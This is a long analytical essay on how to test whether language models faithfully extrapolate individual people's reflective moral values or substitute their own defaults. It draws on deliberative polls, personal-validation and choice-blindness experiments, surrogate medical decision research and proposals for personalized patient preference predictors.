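1. Recruit at least forty people at random, then add ten or more pairs who share their main demographic traits but disagree about one commitment. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean error for forty people has a standard error of about 0.3, small enough to distinguish a mean error of 1 from 0.
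2. Write about twenty moral questions that the records bear on but don't answer. The news study had only about five test items per user, which was too few to tell which users benefited from their own history. Obtain the volunteers' reflective answers and keep them from the model.
3. Ask the model each question without mentioning anyone, then ask what the average person would say. Vary the wording and repeat. For the direction test, keep questions on which the model's own answer is at least 2 points from both its guess about people and the volunteers' real average.
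4. Have the model extrapolate each person's answer from their own record, as a rating from 0 to 10 with a probability for each rating and a short list of reasons. Then repeat with a random person's record, with one on similar topics and, for the pairs, with the partner's record.
5. For each person with one especially telling fact, write down which way the answer should move without it. Delete the fact, ask again, and compare the change with the effect of a harmless rewording.
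6. Have readers match the pairs' extrapolations to their records, first with the full texts and then with only the conclusions and general reasons.
7. Measure how much less accurate the ratings become when a record on similar topics replaces the person's own. Plot the errors with the correct records against the true answers, and find where the line crosses zero.

If the model returns only prose, someone has to turn it into data before the last step. *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to check whether a response logically implies a given statement, and sorts responses into personalised, generic, sycophantic and failed. The sorting requires a known correct answer, which a moral question may lack. But the implication check could still establish whether a paragraph about Ana implies that she would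 accept the 2% charge.

If the model were substituting its own defaults, its ratings would hardly change when someone else's record on the same topic replaced the person's own, and the line of errors would cross zero near the model's default. If the ratings hardly change but the line crosses zero near the population average, the records probably contain too little evidence, or the model can't use it. The model is then guessing about people in general rather than applying its own default.

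Three results together would count against substitution. First, people's own records would produce more accurate ratings than records that only cover the same topics, including within the matched pairs. Second, deleting an informative fact would move the answer in the direction written down beforehand, and by more than rewording does. Third, the remaining errors would cancel out around the population average, and people like Dan, whose views lie between the average and the model's default, would be pulled away from that default.

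## Checking an extrapolation against the person

Several of these tests need each person's true reflective answer, which nobody has. A researcher can approximate it by having people reflect and recording what they think afterwards. The researcher can also show someone the extrapolation and ask whether it is right, which takes much less work, but the person's answer is much easier to misread.

### People who did reflect

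America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll, is a rare record of what hundreds of people thought after reflecting. The voters spent a weekend reading briefings, talking in moderated small groups and hearing from experts who disagreed with one another. Wali and Tayyab used the poll to compare changes in the voters' answers with changes in models' answers.

Each model answered every question twice, first with only a voter's demographic description and then with a briefing added. Neither the models nor the voters saw their first answers the second time. The clearest differences were on five questions about political opponents, such as whether "those people" think clearly. A positive change means the ratings became more hostile.

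| Who answered | Average change (0–10 scale) | Distance from the voters' change |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | −0.21 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

The voters became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1 moved their ratings the wrong way, while Claude, Gemini and Llama moved them the right way but five to seven times too far. DeepSeek hardly changed its answers.

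DeepSeek came closest to the voters' average change, but this is not much of a success, because a model that repeated its first answers would have a change of 0 and be closer still. When people's average change is small, comparing averages favors models that repeat their first answers.

Compared with the voters, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek erred toward hostility and the other three models erred toward goodwill, so the errors don't all point to one shared default. Each model could still have its own default. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by 0.37 for Democrats, 0.41 for Republicans and 0.69 for independents, while the real voters' ratings fell by 0.07, 0.37 and 0.26. GPT-5.1 seems to have assumed that everyone reacts to political arguments in the same way. Wali and Tayyab blame stereotypes of partisans, but that explanation fits the independents poorly, since they have no opposing party and GPT-5.1's ratings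 rose the most for them.

The size of the errors also depended on details of the prompt. When the researchers named the opposing party instead of writing "those people", Gemini's change shrank from −1.36 to −0.34, which is close to the voters' change. This version left out independents, so the two figures don't cover the same people. When the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, both GPT-5.1 and Gemini changed by −0.75. Wali and Tayyab infer that political content causes GPT-5.1's reversal. The same result suggests that more than half of Gemini's apparent response to the briefing could come from having any long text in the prompt.

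GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions than on questions about opponents. It moved in the opposite direction from the voters on 12 of the 47 policy questions and four of the five about opponents. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better on both.

### What the deliberative poll can't settle

A poll like this is a much better standard than a guess, but it provides little evidence of whether a model can extrapolate one person's values. Thirteen demographic facts can't show which of two similar voters would find an argument convincing, so even an ideal predictor would have forecast the same change for both.

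Wali and Tayyab also compared changes by group. If deliberation moves Ana up by 3 points and Ben down by 3, a model that predicts no change for either of them will predict the average change correctly but be wrong about both people.

This kind of cancellation does happen. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large online deliberative polls, one about virtual worlds and the other about generative AI. For each question, they compared pairs of participants to see whether the one who gave the higher answer before deliberation still did so afterwards. Their correlations imply that about 62% of pairs in the virtual worlds poll kept their order on a typical question, compared with about 50% if people's later answers were unrelated to their earlier ones.

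But most of that reshuffling would have happened without deliberation. Among people who only answered the survey twice, about 65% of pairs kept their order. The second poll had a similar gap, with about 66% after deliberation and 69% without it. Some people who only repeated the survey may have thought the questions over in the meantime, but much of the change was probably noise. So if Ana says 2 before a weekend of discussion and 4 after it, the difference is weak evidence about how reflection affected her. A researcher needs a comparison group that only repeats the questions, and should ask Ana more than once.

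Another difference is that the voters talked with one another and heard experts argue, while the models mainly read a briefing. In an exploratory test, Wali and Tayyab added simulated remarks from other participants. GPT-5.1's change fell from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot grew from about 6.5 times the voters' change to 18 times.

One weekend is far from ideal reflection. Some of the voters may have softened toward their opponents because they got to know a few of them, not because they learned anything about politics. Whether that change belongs in a person's extrapolated values depends on whether the chosen procedure counts meeting opponents as gaining information about them or only as a pleasant experience.

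### A description that fits everyone

Ana could read what the model wrote about her and say whether it sounds right. This would avoid the expense of a deliberative poll, but people say yes to many descriptions of themselves.

The classic demonstration is Forer (1949), *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. Forer gave 39 students in a psychology class a personality test, and a week later he handed each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch was the same, and he had taken most of the text from an astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.3.

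One statement was that the reader tends to be self-critical. Of the 39 students, 38 marked it as true, and it probably was true of nearly all of them. Forer's point was that a statement true of everyone can't show that the test revealed anything about one person.

A moral extrapolation can easily have this quality. A model might write, "On reflection, you would still take promises seriously, but you would think harder about the people they affect." Ana and Ben could both agree with this, even though they gave very different answers to the question about promises.

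Liking the sketch also led students to approve of the test. All but one rated the test 4 or 5. One student accepted only five of the thirteen statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test 4. Someone who likes a model's account of their views on one question may likewise trust its next account more than they should.

When someone agrees that an extrapolation fits them, how much that tells us depends on how often people would agree with one that wasn't about them. Kelley and colleagues compared personalised and generic assistants. People said the personalised ones seemed tailored to them about 90% of the time, and the generic ones 72.4% of the time. If half the people in a group have each kind and one of them says their assistant seems tailored, the chance that it is rises from 50% to only about 55%.

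Flattery makes the problem worse. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), 238 people played a simulated investment game and then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants, chosen at random, received favourable predictions, and the other half received unfavourable ones. Participants rated the favourable predictions as more valid, reliable, useful and personalised. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones.

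Extrapolated values are likely to sound flattering, because they describe a better-informed and more thoughtful version of the reader. A model that told everyone they would become more generous might get excellent ratings. Ana probably wouldn't object to being told she would become wiser until she saw what that wiser version of her would do with the loan fund.

A low rating isn't conclusive either. Ana might sincerely reject a correct extrapolation today if it lies at what Yudkowsky calls a medium distance.

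### Defending answers one never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test whether people notice when someone attributes the opposite of their moral view to them. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

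The researchers then asked each person to read out some of their answers and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had come off the form and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should.

Participants noticed about 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of them missed at least one of their two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

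People missed reversals even on questions they had opinions about. The missed reversals moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People noticed more often when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more often than anyone else.

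People may have moral views of their own and still accept the altered form. The form was good evidence of what they had thought, and most people would sooner suspect that they had misread a sentence than that a researcher had glued a false one underneath it. It would presumably be harder to persuade Ana that she doesn't care about promises to the dead, because she drives to a grave every spring.

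An extrapolation is easier to accept in one respect, though, because the person has no earlier answer to compare it with. The people in the park could have remembered what they had said minutes earlier, but Ana has never answered the question about her reflective view. Her ability to explain why she would come to hold the view the model gives her is weak evidence that she would, because people can give reasons for views they never held.

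### Values inferred from a month of chat

People judge more reliably when they have something to compare. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with an AI companion called Day for about a month about work, food, games and whatever else came up. They sent an average of 159 messages each. Each person also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire about 19 basic values, and a model then filled it in on their behalf using only the chats.

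The model's value scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with people's own. On the six-point scale, the scores matched exactly 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. The model tended to overestimate self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and underestimate tradition.

Those errors would be expected if the model were filling gaps with its own default, since models mention autonomy far more often than people do when judging everyday disputes. But the records could also have caused them. People in their twenties chatting about their jobs may say little about tradition, and the model sometimes treated silence as indifference. One man rated the importance of his country's security and stability at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject.

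In a later interview, the participants saw two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen chose their own as the better representation and five chose the model's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. At least eight of those 13 must have preferred their own chart in the blind comparison. People can be impressed by how much a system noticed about them even when it describes them less accurately than they describe themselves.

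The questionnaire wasn't a perfect standard either. One woman who preferred the model's chart realised she had misread some of the questions. Another thought she had chosen too many answers near the middle of the scale. The questionnaire also measured present values, so the study can't show how well people would recognise an extrapolation of their reflective values.

Another part of the study shows how much easier a rating is to interpret alongside a comparison. Models answered questions in each participant's voice, and the participants rated the answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), again without knowing how the models had produced them. On questions the participants had written themselves, answers that drew on their chats averaged 4.8, compared with 3.7 for answers from a persona with random values and 2.3 for answers from a persona designed to be their opposite.

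So a persona with no information about someone could score slightly above the middle of the scale. Some participants explained that its answers were nice, or general enough to fit anyone. The 4.8 is informative mainly because the researchers also measured the 3.7. Part of the difference may be due to style, because the ratings covered how an answer sounded as well as what it said.

The participants also read the model's reasons for its questionnaire answers, which made their judgments of those answers harder to interpret. The man who had rated national security at 5 read that it was "not really something I think about" and decided the model was right. He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded him that he didn't care about something he valued. Yun and colleagues treat his change of mind as a case of trusting an automated system too much.

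### When the check changes the answer

If the second explanation is right, the model's estimate became more accurate because the man read it. Something similar can happen after the kind of trick that Hall and colleagues used. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which people chose one of two options and researchers secretly gave them the other. Some of them then came to like the rejected option more than they had before.

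The example of Ana and Ben shows how this would affect a measurement. Suppose the model again starts from its default of 7 and gives their records half the weight, and that reading the extrapolation moves each of them halfway toward it.

| Person | True answer | Extrapolation | Answer after reading it | Real error | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4.5 | 3.25 | +2.5 | +1.25 |
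| Ben | 8 | 7.5 | 7.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The model looks twice as accurate as it is. The line through the apparent errors still crosses zero at 7, so the direction of the errors would still reveal the default. But the line has a slope of one-third instead of one-half, so a researcher who trusted it would conclude that the model had given the records two-thirds of the weight. The researcher would mistake the model's persuasiveness for close attention to the evidence. If the extrapolations moved people the whole way, every apparent error would disappear.

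Nobody seems to have measured how far people move toward an extrapolation of their own values. Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested a closely related question, whether talking with a model changes people's views when its instructions forbid it to recommend anything. Their results seem to conflict.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing three real dilemmas. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After each dilemma, the participants filled in part of a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

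The conversations shifted people's priorities toward personal aims, such as achievement, relative to social ones. Compared with the readers' priorities, theirs moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, in nearly the same direction for all three models. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08.

Rahman and colleagues found no reliable link between how far participants' values moved and how they rated the model's likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and response quality, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest link. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift might come from spending more time on the dilemma.

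The other experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that participants' views moved in a common direction. In it, 1,173 Americans discussed a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew and what they were assuming. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

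During this stage, 30.1% of the people with the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the group discussion, ratings had changed by about the same amount on average in every condition, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The average direction of change didn't differ either. The chatbot apparently led people to reconsider earlier, but not more overall.

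Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. That is a reasonable conclusion about whether it pushed everyone in the same direction, but it might have moved some people up and others down, which an average would hide. The group discussion could also have erased an earlier influence.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Rahman and colleagues found a shift right after the conversation, but it had disappeared by the next task. Li and colleagues compared total change only after a further discussion, by which time a temporary shift might also have faded. They also asked about policies instead of basic values, so they could have missed a change in priorities.

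The two studies also used their models differently. In the advice study, every conversation opened with a request for the main considerations, so the model supplied them and chose which to emphasise. The reflection chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences and let people look up facts for themselves. A model that asks Ana for her reasons may affect her answer less than one that lists reasons for her, but neither study tested this.

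If Ana changes her mind after reading an extrapolation, the change isn't necessarily a measurement error. The model may have correctly predicted that a particular argument would convince her, which is part of what a correct extrapolation would do. But she might also be talked into agreeing with a wrong extrapolation, so her agreement after reading just one doesn't show whether it was correct.

### Asking in a way that could prove the model wrong

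The most informative approach is to show Ana the extrapolation only after she has reflected. The researcher stores the model's prediction, gives her the relevant facts and the best arguments on several sides, and asks for her answer some days later. Volunteers could be divided at random into three groups. One would reflect without seeing their extrapolations, another would only answer the questions twice, and the third would read their extrapolations first. The first group's answers would test the model, the second group's would show how much answers change without reflection, and the third group's would show how much reading an extrapolation changes people's answers.

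Reflection takes time, so a researcher will sometimes have to rely on Ana's reaction to the text. Ana should then choose between two extrapolations instead of rating a single text. One should come from her own record and the other from the record of someone like Clara, who shares her background but disagrees with her about promises. This is blind matching with Ana as the reader. Both texts should be equally fluent and flattering, and they should leave out graves, watches and other details that would reveal which one is hers.

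Asking about each step of the argument separately also helps. Forer's students accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements, but only 12 of the 39 students agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Forer concluded that an overall verdict is more misleading than judgements of specific statements. If the model predicts that Ana would accept the 2% charge, she could say whether she believes the prediction's assumptions about the families the fund turns away, and whether learning that they were wrong would matter to her.

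Some of the steps shown to Ana should be false. The researcher could mix in a few from Clara's extrapolation, or a claim that Ana once said something she never said, and tell her afterwards. If Ana accepts nine of ten of her own steps, her approval means very little if she also accepts eight of ten borrowed ones, but a good deal if she accepts only two of them.

To separate a good prediction from a persuasive one, the researcher can randomly assign people to read either an argument that they would end up near 2 or an equally good argument that they would end up near 7. If people mostly endorse whichever conclusion they are given, their agreement measures persuasion. If Ana resists the 7 and Clara resists the 2, the researcher can learn something about them from their verdicts.

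Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before any conversation with a model, or measuring them again later. For Ana, it would be better to do both, and to wait at least a few days after she has read the text before the second measurement. That would give a temporary shift time to fade, while a change from an argument she really accepts should last longer. Even lasting agreement wouldn't prove the original prediction right, because the effects of persuasion can last too.

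Ana's objections may be more useful than her approval, provided they are specific. "That doesn't sound like me" could mean that the extrapolation is wrong, or just that it is unflattering or far from her present view. If she says "I don't keep promises out of guilt, and I'd have gone to the grave even if nobody had asked me," she contradicts a particular step in the model's argument. She might also accept every step and still resist the conclusion, in which case she may simply need more time. If she likes the conclusion but rejects every step toward it, the model has not shown how her own values would lead her to it.

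## Ways to keep the person's values in the extrapolation

Unlike Ana, an unconscious patient can't object to an extrapolation that gets them wrong. When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors often turn to relatives. In the United States, among other places, relatives are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, even if they themselves would prefer something else. Bioethicists call this standard *substituted judgment*. Despite its name, it forbids substitution in the sense used here, because relatives must not replace the patient's values with their own.

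### How well relatives do

Researchers have asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, then asked a relative or someone else close to them to predict the answers. In one scenario, quoted in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of people. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked the person making them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

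In many of the errors, predictors seem to substitute their own wishes for the other person's. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) studied 60 students paired with a parent and 361 elderly outpatients paired with the person they had chosen to decide for them. The predictions were closer to the predictor's own wishes than to the other person's, and most errors came from wrongly assuming that both wanted the same thing.

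When relatives predicted what a family member would want, predictions that matched their own wishes were right more often than predictions that didn't. Relatives often want the same things, so someone who avoided their own answer would do worse. Telling people to set their own outlook aside may not work either. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, relatives tended to project their own life stories onto family members even when told to imagine the other person's. Telling a model to ignore its own values might fail in the same way.

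### Training a model on one patient

As a statistical alternative, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying the population about treatments and predicting a patient's wishes from those of people with similar demographic traits. Critics objected that what similar people want is the wrong kind of evidence for deciding a patient's care. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. The P4 is a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires.

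The paper's example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. The population survey might show that most young women like S would not want tube feeding to continue, but a P4 might find signs in her own writing that she would.

Some critics object that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preference. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives, who may accurately report what a patient recently said without knowing the reasons behind it. That reply works if the patient has already answered the question. If the patient hasn't, their reasons often connect their known views to the new case, and a predictor that ignores those reasons has little to extrapolate from.

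Patients may also care how others work out their wishes. For example, someone might not want doctors to consult their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude sources in advance or refuse the predictor altogether. Annoni objects to giving the prediction authority, because even a correct prediction isn't a decision the patient made.

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, worry that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the view most common in its original training text, even if the patient held the opposite view. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, call this a technical problem, because developers can control how strongly the personal material changes the model. But stronger training on that material can't supply an opinion it doesn't contain.

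Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if S's emails state her view, her family would do better to read the emails, with their dates and context. If they don't, the model fills the gap with general patterns from its original training and presents the result as her view. Marchegiani also describes Alice, whose church taught that withdrawing life support is a sin. She had recently confided doubts to a friend but kept repeating the church's view to her family for fear of judgment. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce that view because it appears more often.

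The dilemma leaves out indirect evidence, which is what most records contain. For example, explicit statements were very rare in the study based on one-hour interviews. Ana's family could read about every drive to the grave and still have to infer what she would think about a different promise. A predictor would be useful if it made such inferences better than her family does.

Nobody knows yet whether a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would keep the person's values. Earp and colleagues had not finished a prototype by April 2026. The closest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, in which Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used other machine-learning methods on data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict preferences about treatment after cardiac arrest, not reflective moral views. The predictions reached 70.6% accuracy, and the Technical University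 of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* reports that the system did as well as or better than the participants' relatives.

Earp and colleagues also cite simulations of 1,052 people, built from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers on a social survey about 85% as often as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched about 68%. Marchegiani points out that the researchers who built the simulations put the interviews in the prompt and did no fine-tuning.

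Fine-tuning can reproduce someone's manner. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes a model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, whose answers readers couldn't reliably tell from his own. But few people have published as much as Dennett, and in the digital-twin study, further training on people's earlier answers brought no significant gain. A model that has learned Ana's phrasing but not her values could make it harder to notice when its own moral defaults replace hers.

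### Asking the person

If the person is available, a model can ask about a gap instead of filling it. For example, if it can't tell whether Ana's drives express a duty or a fondness for ritual, it can ask whether she would feel equally bound by a promise to burn a friend's letters.

One well-chosen answer can count as much as several ordinary pieces of evidence. In the earlier calculation, Ana's record had four pieces of evidence, each with a variance of 4, and the model's default moved her estimate from 2 to 4.5. An answer with a variance of 1 would count as four more pieces, raising the weight on her evidence from one-half to two-thirds. If that answer also pointed to 2, the estimate would fall to about 3.7.

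Some evidence from moral questions suggests that direct answers help. In the kidney experiment, simple statistical models predicted a person's choices well from examples of their other choices. The same examples improved the language models' predictions only a little, and earlier conversations did not improve the relatives' predictions in the 2006 review. So asking helps only if whoever makes the prediction can use the answer.

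People also have to be willing to answer. Campaigns have encouraged people for decades to record their medical wishes in advance, but few do. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a P4 could draft such a document while the person can still edit it. That would save effort, but people often fail to notice when a form misstates their views, so they might approve the model's guesses along with their own opinions. Questions can also suggest their own answers, as "Would you really let a neighbour lose her home over a promise?" does, and even a neutral question yields only Ana's present view.

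### A profile the person can correct

Most people could check a one-page description of their values, which isn't possible with years of their own messages. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values that seemed to explain them. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from that description.

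To measure how much useful information a profile kept, they calculated how much it improved the predictions, on a logarithmic scale, compared with knowing nothing about the person. They then divided this by the improvement from the person's original ratings. On the four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the information. Suppose a model that knows nothing about someone gives their actual answer a probability of 50%, and their original ratings raise this to 60%. A profile that kept 70% of the information would raise it to about 57%.

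The profiles predicted ratings better than demographic facts did, except in a survey of American political opinions. In that survey, and in one on toxic language, giving each of eight groups a shared profile worked about as well as giving each person their own. A profile that seems personal can therefore contain little useful information beyond the person's type.

Grouping worked less well on the dataset of moral judgments, which suggests that moral values don't reduce to a few types. However, the "raters" in that dataset appear to be thousands of written values rather than people. The results therefore show that a model can recover a value from judgments that follow from it, which is easier than describing a person whose values conflict. People also didn't correct their own profiles in Sorensen and colleagues' main experiments.

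*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature-search tool that infers a profile of a user's research interests, rather than their morals, from papers they choose. The tool cites a passage for each statement in the profile and lets the user edit or switch off any statement. In automated tests, 97% of the statements from the model chosen for the tool were consistent with the cited papers. But the 21 people who used the tool found errors the tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated their expertise or treated something true of a few papers as true of all their work. Models asked to predict which outputs users would find satisfactory never did better than always guessing the most common verdict. For now, another model is a poor replacement for the person in checking the profile.

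If Ana could read her profile, she could catch what the summary left out. For example, if it said only that she "values family traditions", she could add her reason for visiting the grave. If she never saw the profile, every later extrapolation might start without that reason.

### Labels, alternatives and silence

Instead of a P4, Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find what the patient wrote about a decision and show it word for word, with its date and source, sorted into evidence for and against. She has not tested it. The tool would expose private messages more than a P4 would. It would also leave families to weigh conflicting statements themselves, which she considers an advantage.

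Even this tool would have to interpret the patient. Marchegiani's sample output cites "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence that Alice would want treatment to continue, and her signing up as an organ donor as evidence that she wouldn't. Both inferences depend on assumptions about believers or donors. A model that extrapolates values has to infer even more, because people's messages don't contain conclusions they would reach only after further reflection. Labeling each claim as stated by the person, inferred from the record or supplied by the model would therefore help.

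An output about Ana and promises to the dead might look like this, with the same invented figures as before:

Ana says that the dead cannot release you from a promise. She drives to the grave because she told her grandmother she would, so the model infers that she feels bound by the promise itself, not just by family custom. The model supplies the claim that helping the living matters more because the dead can no longer suffer, but nothing in the record suggests that Ana accepts this. On a scale from 0 (never permissible) to 10 (entirely permissible), it estimates her answer at 3.5 starting from the average person's view, or 4.5 starting from the model's own. If the grave visits express guilt rather than commitment, those estimates become 5.5 and 6.5. The model leaves open whether Ana would break the promise to save a life, because the record contains nothing comparable.

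A reader can delete the claim the model supplied and see whether anything still supports a higher number. The four estimates also show what to ask Ana next. Changing the starting assumption moves the answer by 1 point, but changing the interpretation of the visits moves it by 2, so asking her about guilt would be more useful than getting better data on the average person.

The labels are only useful if they are accurate. Models are poor at estimating how much they have invented about a user, and in the interview study nearly all the wrong predictions came with a supporting quotation. The labels therefore need testing, for example by deleting a cited passage and checking whether the answer changes.

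When a model offers several estimates, people can choose the one they already favoured. A relative who wants Ana's money spent on the living could choose the 6.5. The estimates may also share an error that readers can't detect from the listed assumptions. The case for offering several estimates rests on the arithmetic here, and we would need an experiment to learn whether readers use the range well.

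Declining to answer is the most reliable way to prevent substitution, but a model that declined wherever the interview audit found no relevant evidence would have done so almost half the time. The model also has to recognise when a record lacks relevant evidence, and models sometimes take that lack to mean the person was indifferent. In a hospital, someone must decide anyway. If the model declines, the question goes back to relatives, who may substitute their own wishes but would at least know that they were the ones deciding.

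### Between echoing and substitution

A model that isn't allowed to add anything to Ana's record can only repeat her present views. To extrapolate, it has to introduce a fact, an argument or a way of settling a conflict between her values. But if it is allowed to add anything that looks like an improvement, its own moral default will often look like one. Stricter rules against substitution therefore make a model more likely to repeat her present views, while looser rules make it more likely to substitute its own default.

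Some ways of scoring personalisation make echoing more likely. In their constraint-checking method, Li and colleagues count a response as personalised only if it logically implies the user's stored preference. If Ana had a stored preference for refusing interest, a correct prediction that she would change her mind after learning some fact would fail that test.

The P4 raises the opposite difficulty. Suppose a patient wants to live but is so afraid of needles that she would have refused an injection. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that the P4 should favour what fits her deeper values, so her fear shouldn't rule the injection out. That seems right, but the usual test of accuracy compares predictions with what people say they would choose, so it could count an answer in favour of the injection as an error. The P4 also needs a way to distinguish a person's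 values from obstacles to them. It might treat a fear of needles as an obstacle and a religious objection to blood transfusion as a value, but a developer with different views might classify them differently.

One reasonable compromise is to let the model supply facts but not priorities. It could tell Ana how many families her loan fund turns away and what happens to them, since someone can check that. It couldn't assume that making more loans matters more than refusing interest unless her record or her answer supported it. This would prevent the most direct way of substituting the model's values for hers. The model could still steer her by choosing which facts to mention, and if Ana has no settled priority, it would have to offer alternatives or decline.

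### Can an adviser improve people by their own standards?

Some philosophers have proposed moral advisers that would help people live up to their own values rather than a built-in theory such as utilitarianism. Lang defends a version that keeps two models of its user, one as they are and one as they want to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. If an aspiring vegetarian asks whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host, the adviser might remind them that they want to give up meat.

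The user might reply that they no longer care about being vegetarian. The adviser may have misunderstood them, they may have changed, or they may be disowning a value they still hold because it has become inconvenient. Lang calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. An adviser that always held people to their earlier values would block real change, but if it accepted every new statement, it would endorse their excuses too.

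Both policies echo values the person has held, either older or newer ones. The adviser can substitute its own values once it tries to judge which changes are real. A model that favours vegetarianism might attribute a lapsed vegetarian's change to weakness of will but a lapsed hunter's to moral growth. One could test for this by giving the model matched stories in which people abandon opposite values for equally good or bad reasons.

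Lang proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user question each other. The adviser might ask whether the user's beliefs had ever seemed too demanding before, and whether the user had lived up to them anyway. A sudden, unexplained change in the user's values would need more justification than a small one. If the matter stayed unclear, the adviser would leave its picture of the user unchanged for the time being. Guilt would be some evidence, but not proof, that the user still held the old value. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, and an adviser that held him to his stated principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

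The philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that such advisers can work, because he thinks values don't form a consistent system from which one can derive answers to new cases. He also objects that a personalised model tries to predict what people must decide for themselves. Lang replies that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user, and borrows from Agnes Callard the idea that deliberation can't resolve some conflicts between a person's values.

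Even "their own standards" can be ambiguous. Lang discusses a case from Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu in which a utilitarian gives up strict utilitarianism because the advice they receive is so demanding. This change is a failure by their old standards but the correction of a mistake by their new ones. An adviser can point this out, but it can't use the person's standards to judge the change without first choosing which standards count.

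Lang argues for his design from philosophy and presents no trial of it. He makes a good case that a model could help Ana notice inconsistencies, learn relevant facts and think about whether her loyalty to her grandmother is still what she wants it to be. But the design depends on her taking part. If she could reconcile two of her values only by making a decision, a model working without her won't find that decision in her record.
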